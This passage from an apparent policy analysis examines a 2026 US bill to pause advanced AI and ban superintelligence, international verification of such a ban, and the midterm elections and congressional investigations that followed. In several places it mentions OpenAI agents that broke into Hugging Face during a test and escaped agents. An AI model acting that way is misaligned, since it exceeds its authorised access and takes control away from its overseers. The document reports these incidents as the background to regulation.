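Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would temporarily stop work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The European Union uses the same threshold in its AI law to identify the models with the greatest potential risks. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke of the medical breakthroughs he hoped for. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed this threshold in 2023, so the pause would probably cover most major new models from the leading companies, not just the few most powerful ones.

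The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A board of experts would advise the department. Companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department, which the government could revoke if the company broke the rules.

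Checking plans before development begins is the most useful part of this for the kind of accident that prompted the bill. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before the company had released anything, so a regulator that only approved releases would have acted too late. The department would also monitor systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. That last duty is sensible, though a system that met the definition might be hard to destroy.

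| | Sanders' letter, August 10 | The bill, September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to stop | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Every developer in the United States |
| Force | Voluntary | Prison and loss of the right to do business |
| What would stop | Development of more advanced AI, not defined | Work on systems above 10^25 operations, and superintelligence permanently |
| End of the pause | Not stated | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
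| Other countries | No demand | International agreements and export controls |

The bill supplies most of what the letter lacked. It would bind Google, which Sanders had left out in August. Emanuel had asked what a pause would be for, and under the bill the government would use the time to build a regulator. The bill's end condition is also easier to meet than the one in Sanders' data center bill, which required Congress to pass further laws.

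But the condition for ending the pause concerns the government's readiness rather than the safety of AI. A president who disliked the pause could end it within months by filling the department quickly and approving weak rules, while one who liked it could keep it going for years by leaving posts empty. The Senate could also prolong it by refusing to confirm a secretary. The sponsors might have done better to set a deadline or list the tests that the rules had to include.

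### Agreements with other countries

The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on this, but the domestic pause would take effect without waiting for these efforts. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address the lack of an international agreement.

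Xi Jinping was on a state visit to Washington that week, and Sanders urged Trump to work with him on limits that included a ban. Khanna asked only for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Trump had told the United Nations the day before that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill would have made him responsible for negotiating a ban on superintelligence.

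### The speech of December 1

Sanders returned to the Senate floor on December 1, after the midterms, and called AI a "national emergency". In the 13-minute speech he asked for a law that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, the two main parts of the bill. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than humans. He said he was no expert and that Congress should listen to the people who are.

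Sanders said the experts' fears might be misplaced, but "I would rather be safe than sorry." He compared AI to an unsafe toy that injures children, which the authorities would investigate, and to a restaurant whose food makes customers sick, which they would shut down. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes his complaint that Congress allows AI "without even the most basic safeguards".

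New medicines would have been a better comparison for Sanders than the toy and the restaurant, because a manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe before selling it, and his bill would put AI under a similar rule. In the toy and restaurant cases, the government acts after someone gets hurt, which would be too late if Sanders is right about extinction.

Some of his evidence also supported his conclusion only weakly. He cited recent outages that had disrupted banks, air travel and email as a possible beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns", but the Trump administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks. He called the success of local measures against data centers in November "an unmistakable message", though voters can restrict data centers without having a view on superintelligence. A Politico poll that Giella cites is more relevant, since it found that about two thirds of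 Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That fits reasonably well with the October survey in which a third called the risk of extinction high, as many people presumably consider the risk moderate but not high.

### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Someone who shares Sanders' fears might still doubt that a law can ban a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. The ban has to work before anyone builds such a system, but both parts of the definition describe what a finished system can do. A company might not know that its model could disempower humanity until the model tried. Tests can help, but Anthropic's had been inconclusive even for a much lower threshold.

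The prison sentences make the difficulty worse, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. An engineer facing 20 years in prison could reasonably argue that "most domains or tasks" is too vague.

The bill's design partly addresses this problem. Treaties on nuclear weapons work partly because inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium without having to judge whether a country has a working bomb. The threshold of 10^25 operations could serve a similar purpose, because a company can calculate in advance roughly how much computing a training run will take. The regulator can also test for the precursors while a model is still far from superintelligence. Together, the threshold and the precursors make the regulator less dependent on the vague definition.

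But computing power is a much worse proxy than plutonium. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same number of operations, so a dangerous model could one day fall below a fixed threshold. Many harmless models are already above it. The department would need the power to change the threshold quickly. On balance, the objection is a reason to attach the bill's criminal penalties to measurable acts, such as starting a large training run without approval, but not a strong reason to have no ban at all.

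### Whether anyone could check a ban abroad

The harder problem, as people who want a treaty concede, is making sure that other countries obey. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on work done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposes an international body to monitor AI development, enforce bans on large training runs and restrict research. The speaker admits that some methods for checking compliance may not work, and that it is difficult to tell dangerous AI activity from harmless activity.

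The first part of such a treaty looks feasible. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and watch the sites. But they would also have to know what the chips were doing, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve customers with a permitted one.

Restricting research is even harder. A better training method can fit in a short paper or in one person's head, and each improvement reduces the number of chips a cheater would need to hide. A treaty that controlled only hardware would therefore get weaker every year.

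The speaker would respond to violations with measures ranging from sanctions to destroying the infrastructure. Threatening to bomb another country's data centers might deter cheating, but threatening a nuclear power such as China or Russia would itself risk catastrophe. Sanders and Casar propose no such threat. They mention agreements, allies and export controls, and leave enforcement to later negotiators.

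Their best reply is that verification can be useful without being perfect. A government that expects to be caught nine times out of ten may not try to cheat, particularly if it also fears losing control of the system. Steinhauser, who would not endorse the ban, had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. But the bill would stop American work before anyone has negotiated inspections. This is risky because the negotiations could fail, and the sponsors do not say what the United States should do if that happens.

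### Whether the bill would protect the largest companies

Chastain (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Uses AI Extinction Fears to Push for Government Regulation*, raised a different worry on a conservative blog, writing that Sanders' regulations "could strengthen the very tech monopolies he claims to oppose". The charge is awkward for Sanders, who had spent the year attacking "Big Tech oligarchs".

Licensing can favor the leading firms. Charters, development plans and approvals all cost money, and OpenAI or Google can spread that cost over far more customers than a new company can. The leading firms can also hire the regulator's former staff and help write its rules. The pause might protect their position even more if they could keep selling their existing models while nobody could train a competing one.

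The threshold protects the smallest companies, because a training run of 10^25 operations costs millions of dollars and most startups build on other companies' models. It would protect fewer of them over time, because the threshold is fixed and computing gets cheaper. The companies most likely to suffer are mid-sized ones that have enough money to challenge the leaders but don't yet have a product that could support them during a pause.

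However, OpenAI and Anthropic are valued as highly as they are largely because investors expect their future models to be far more capable than today's. A permanent ban would limit those capabilities, so it seems unlikely to benefit the leading companies. The objection is therefore stronger against the charters and the pause than against the ban, and Congress could weaken it by basing fees on company size or limiting sales of existing advanced models during the pause. Sanders might also accept a few entrenched companies in exchange for control, since a department can inspect five laboratories more easily than five hundred.

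## The midterm results and the Congress that follows

Sanders and Casar wrote their superintelligence bill during a Congress that was not going to pass it. Democrats won both chambers on November 3. When they take control on January 3, 2027, they will gain power over hearings, subpoenas and floor votes, which they lacked in both chambers in August.

### Seats and winners

By November 22, Democrats had won at least 258 House seats and Republicans at least 173, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Four races were still open, including two in Louisiana headed for a December runoff. The Democrats' 44-seat gain gave them their best House result since 1992. In the Senate they reached 56 seats, counting Sanders and King. Mary Peltola won the last of these on November 17, beating the Republican incumbent in Alaska, according to Hanson's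 (2026) *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*.

Several of the winners had campaigned against data centers. Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted in Ohio by about 50 percent to 46, according to the nearly complete count in ABC News' *Democrats take the House* (2026). Troy Jackson, who replaced Graham Platner after Platner left the Maine race in July, unseated Susan Collins. He led by 54 percent to 46 with four fifths of the expected vote counted. James Talarico, who won the Senate race in Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

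Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas. She had campaigned for a data center moratorium until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Their positions were closer by the election, because Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator in September to stop issuing permits for data centers.

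David Crowley won the governorship of Wisconsin after narrowly beating Francesca Hong in the Democratic primary. He had opposed her proposed moratorium on data centers, but he came to support one after his Republican opponent pressed him to be tougher on the industry. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition to data centers, found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor favored stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 favored bans or moratoriums, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

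### What the ballot measures decided

Voters also decided directly on data centers in dozens of places, and nearly everywhere the opponents won. The published totals differ:

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 41 | Local measures in ten states on which the side against data centers won | Stanciuc |
| 39 of 41 | The same number of measures, with two losses | Reason |
| At least 38 | Jurisdictions that approved bans or restrictions | Newsroom America |
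| 44 of 47, or all but one | A longer list, with eight results still incomplete on November 10 | Slade and colleagues |
| 46 of 47 | Measures restricting data centers, as reported in December | Giella |

The count of 41 comes from the election site Ballotpedia and from CNBC, and it includes more than restrictions that passed. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists outright bans, moratoriums, and bans on sites that use more than 25 megawatts, but also pro-data-center proposals that voters rejected. Some measures were only advisory. The exception usually cited is Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down extra reviews of industrial projects, including data centers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) mentions a second exception but does not name it.

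The figure of 38 counts places instead of measures, so a town that voted on two measures is counted once. It appears in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarizes an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton. The total of 47 seems to come from a longer list that More Perfect Union, a progressive media outlet, published a week after the election. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) gives two figures for how many of the 47 passed, all but one in one place and 44 in another. Newsweek's December figure of 46 matches the first. On any of these counts, opponents of data centers won more than nine times out of ten.

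The measures are much weaker evidence about the country as a whole. Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on them, 77 percent in favor of some restriction. The total is under 3 percent of the votes counted in the Texas Senate race. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Local questions like these also tend to reach the ballot where a project or an organized opposition already exists. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, voters approved a ban and recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the project.

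None of the measures described in this coverage would restrict the development of AI models.

### How much AI explains the result

In an NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But in NBC's October poll, only 3 percent had named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country.

The exit poll and the October poll can both be right, because a voter can call five issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. The exit poll shows that data centers were on many voters' minds, and the October poll shows that very few voters put them first. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reached the same conclusion from its exit polls, in which data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. The networks have usually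 shared their exit polling, so the CBS figures may come from the same exit poll.

Prices came first in most of the other surveys. About 4 in 10 of the roughly 80,000 voters in the AP Voter Poll considered the economy the most important issue, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*). Three quarters described the economy as either not good or poor (ABC News, 2026, *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows*). Before the election, Gallup found that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In its report on the House majority, carried by ABC News, the Associated Press attributed the sweep to anger over high prices and the Iran war and to concern about corruption.

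The 2018 midterms also suggest that Democrats could have gained 44 House seats without AI as an issue. They gained 40 that year, during Trump's first term, when hardly any voters had heard of data centers. Peltola's race in Alaska was mostly about the cost of living, and when she talked about electricity, she talked about village homes paying $1,500 a month for it.

Newsweek made the strongest claim for AI's influence. Its scorecard rates every member of Congress from skeptic to booster of AI, and *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. But the article does not give the number of boosters among the Republicans who won. If most House Republicans are boosters, most of the losers would be too, whatever voters thought of AI. The Senate figure is even less reliable. Newsweek counts "two of the five"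 defeated incumbents, "or 60 percent", as boosters, but two of five is 40 percent, and one of the two it names, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for an open seat.

Some evidence also weighs against a large effect. Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, according to an analysis of ad data that Reason cites. Reason attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centers, which left Democrats little to gain from the issue. Another possibility is that Democrats who won easily ran few of these ads because campaigns advertise most heavily in close races. Neither explanation rules out that the ads were ineffective. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, with Democrats spending over three times as much as Republicans.

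Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, published an exit poll by Hart Research that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power has an interest in that finding, and the poll measured which party voters preferred on the issue, not how many changed their vote. CBS found that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted Republican.

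AI and prices may be parts of the same explanation. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election "was about costs and corruption". Voters saw developers get tax breaks while their own electricity bills went up, and a data center was a visible local example of both complaints. On balance, data centers probably helped Democrats somewhat, mainly by giving voters someone to blame for an unpopular economy. The exit poll figures reported so far do not measure fear of losing control of AI separately, so there is no good evidence that Sanders' warning moved votes in either direction.

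### The promised investigations

In August, Axios expected investigations and subpoenas if Democrats retook either chamber. They retook both, but cannot issue subpoenas until they take control of the committees in January. By late November, it was clear that many of them mostly wanted to investigate things other than what Casar had asked for.

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks members' promises in their own words. In the days before its November 24 update, the promises were about Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. Members wanted to know whether Nvidia had complied with American export controls and whether the Trump administration had protected the company.

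| Member | What they promised or demanded | Position from January |
|---|---|---|
| Hakeem Jeffries | A "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department | In line to be Speaker |
| Elizabeth Warren | Answers from Nvidia's executives and board on export controls | In line to chair the Senate banking committee |
| Andy Kim | Sworn testimony from Nvidia's chief executive and two Cabinet secretaries | Needs a chair's support |
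| Robert Garcia | Answers about Trump's role in Nvidia's choice of chief executive | In line to chair the House oversight committee |
| Frank Pallone | A "bold agenda" to "rein in Big Tech" | In line to chair the House energy and commerce committee |
| Ed Markey | So many subpoenas that technology executives would have to "plant new forests" | Needs a chair's support |

None of these six statements mentions the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Markey's joke doesn't amount to a plan. Pallone's committee handles most technology policy, so it is the most likely place in the House for a hearing on the agents, but his promise is too general to count as a commitment to hold one.

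Committee control still helps Casar a great deal, because from January the committees can hold the hearings he requested without Republican support. Delia Ramirez, who led the letter to Johnson with him, is in line to chair the House cybersecurity subcommittee and would not need to be persuaded to hold one. A subcommittee chair usually depends on the full committee's chair for a subpoena, but a credible threat of one is often enough to get a witness to accept an invitation.

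Sanders is in line to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions again, because the senior member of the new majority party normally takes over. He could then schedule the hearing on Bezos's plans for factory robots that Cassidy did not, and call Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to talk about jobs. The committee also deals with public health and biomedical research, so it could examine the AI-designed viruses described at the start of his August letter. A bill banning superintelligence would more naturally go to the commerce committee, so Sanders could use his hearings to promote his bill but probably could not advance it himself.

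AI executives would also be easier to question than Trump's officials. A president can claim executive privilege to keep some of his administration's deliberations secret, but a private company cannot. If an executive defied a subpoena, Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, so Congress might have to sue instead, though few executives would want a public fight. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, reports that several large Washington law firms have started hiring lawyers to help clients handle the new Congress.

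The larger obstacle is competition for the committees' time. Democrats plan quick votes on Medicaid and health insurance credits in their first 100 days and have promised to investigate how Trump and his family have grown richer in office. National Journal's *Democrats lay groundwork for a firehose of legislative and investigative efforts* (2026) also predicts attempts to impeach Cabinet members. Representative Tom Suozzi of New York wants House Democrats to spend three quarters of their time on the cost of living. A hearing on escaped AI agents would not fit well with the focus on either the cost of living or Trump's finances.

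### What the Republican Congress chose to investigate

Before the new Congress in January, three Republican-led House committees, on intelligence, foreign affairs and competition with China, arranged to interview Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on December 1 and the company's general counsel the next day. Nvidia's board had just reinstated Huang after pressure from Trump. A spokesperson for the intelligence committee said the reinstatement "changes nothing".

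Newsweek reported that week that Huang was testifying to Congress. The committees had planned a transcribed interview, which is normally private, but Casar had asked for a public hearing under oath.

The Republican chairs of the three committees, Rick Crawford, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, said that neither Nvidia's internal investigation nor Huang's return removed "the national security threats and questions". Senator John Curtis of Utah asked who in the government had weighed in with the board. These Republicans were publicly challenging a decision Trump had supported, which shows they could investigate an AI company against the president's wishes when they cared about the subject.

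The Nvidia investigation concerned export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. It fit the aim that Johnson and his committee chairs had stated for AI policy since March, which was to beat China. Under that policy they saw a company that might have helped a rival catch up as a target, but most of them did not see a company that had lost control of its own agents that way, although Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Democrats were just as eager to pursue Nvidia, so this investigation is the most likely to continue smoothly into the new Congress.

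### The votes for a pause in 2027

The new seats change the vote count for a pause bill. The table updates the August count using the 258 House seats Democrats had secured by November 22. It again assumes that everyone votes and that the whole Democratic side votes yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic side in 2027 | Republicans needed in August 2026 | Republicans needed in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
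| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 13 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 of 100 | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 258 | 3 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 20 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 258 | 75 | 32 |

If Trump signed the bill, a united Democratic side would need only four Republican senators to pass it. To override a veto, it would need a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate and 32 in the House, nearly a fifth of those there. The House number would fall to 28 if Democrats won all four open races.

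Democrats could reduce the four to zero by changing how the Senate applies its 60-vote rule, which takes only a simple majority. Both parties have done this for nominations. But the change would not help Democrats overcome a veto, and it would let the next Republican majority pass bills without 60 votes too. Few senators would accept that for a bill that Trump could veto.

The assumption of unity is unrealistic. No senator is known to have joined Sanders' superintelligence bill, and Warner and Fetterman had attacked a halt to data center construction, a milder measure than a pause in AI development. If both voted no, Sanders would need 6 Republicans to end debate and 13 to override a veto. Scott Peters, a moderate House Democrat from California, described the AI discussion so far as "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact", according to Bracy. Many members of the larger House majority come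 from formerly Republican districts and have reason to be careful.

A smaller measure would have a better chance if it were attached to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defense bill. Lawmakers were already trying this in late 2026 with controls on chip exports. Required safety tests for advanced models could plausibly pass that way. A pause in all advanced AI would be a far larger measure, and Trump would probably veto the whole defense bill rather than accept it.

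### Trump's signature

Trump did not soften much during the campaign. In August he posted that communities should reject data centers only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". After outages disrupted banks and air travel in November, he said he was not worried. Revell (2026) stresses in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto over any federal legislation. The Associated Press expected he might stall a federal crackdown on data centers.

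His administration's conduct has been less consistent than his statements. It had already used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, so it can hardly object in principle to the government having that power. It might still object to a law that subjects the power to conditions, deadlines and appeals. But a bill like Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would be far easier for Trump to sign than a pause, because it would let companies keep building and give his own officials the power to shut models down.

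### Forecasts for a frontier-model law

Shakeel Hashim of the AI policy publication Transformer predicted after the election that a bill regulating frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, would pass in early 2027. He thought Trump might even sign it.

This is worth taking seriously because senators had negotiated in September over a power to block unsafe models, OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed some form of government mechanism, and only four Republican votes are needed. Cruz, who blocked Warner's AI safety bill in September, will also stop chairing the commerce committee, and a Democratic majority leader can give such a bill floor time and a proper vote.

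The new House also has at least one member who has written this kind of law, Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who was one of the main authors of his state's AI act. He defeated a Republican on the energy and commerce committee, and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, would not be surprised to see him join that committee.

Expecting a law by spring looks optimistic, though. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September, and their hardest question was whether a federal law should override state AI laws. Industry will probably demand that in return for its support. Democrats also did well in state elections, which gives them more state laws to protect and less reason to trade them away. To meet a spring date, Congress would have to settle within weeks a dispute it had failed to settle in two years. A law sometime in 2027 still seems quite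 possible.

### Newton's warning from social media

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, was less confident that a majority would produce a law. He wrote that Congress argued for years after the 2016 election about regulating social media but never passed meaningful regulation, which left most of the regulating to judges and juries. Newsroom America lists three mistakes he thought Democrats could repeat.

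One problem is that nobody agrees on a goal or on what "safe" AI means. Newton argued that restricting data centers would mostly "buy time". Sanders has a clearer goal than most of his colleagues, but few of them share it.

Another risk is having no fallback bill. The Democratic majority is too small to defeat a filibuster or a veto, and the industry will push to override state laws. If Democrats insist on their preferred bill, they could pass nothing while the companies keep working. Lieu's kill switch bill, which has a Republican cosponsor, is an obvious alternative.

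Newton also worried that the people pressing for rules rarely talk to each other. They include more than 800 local groups fighting data centers, the parents of children harmed by chatbots, and political committees focused on AI safety. This is a weakness because the local groups have most of the voters, and those groups could lose interest before Congress reached a safety bill if companies resolved their complaints.

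The comparison with social media is useful but inexact, because the summer's incidents gave lawmakers specific failures to legislate against. Newton noted that the industry itself is now calling for guardrails, but this is a weaker difference, since Zuckerberg publicly called for new internet rules in 2019 and Congress did not write them.

Congress's experience with social media also suggests caution about what Casar can achieve with hearings. In April 2018, after a political consulting firm misused Facebook users' data, Congress questioned Zuckerberg for two days in heavily publicized hearings. They put much information on the record, but no federal privacy law followed.
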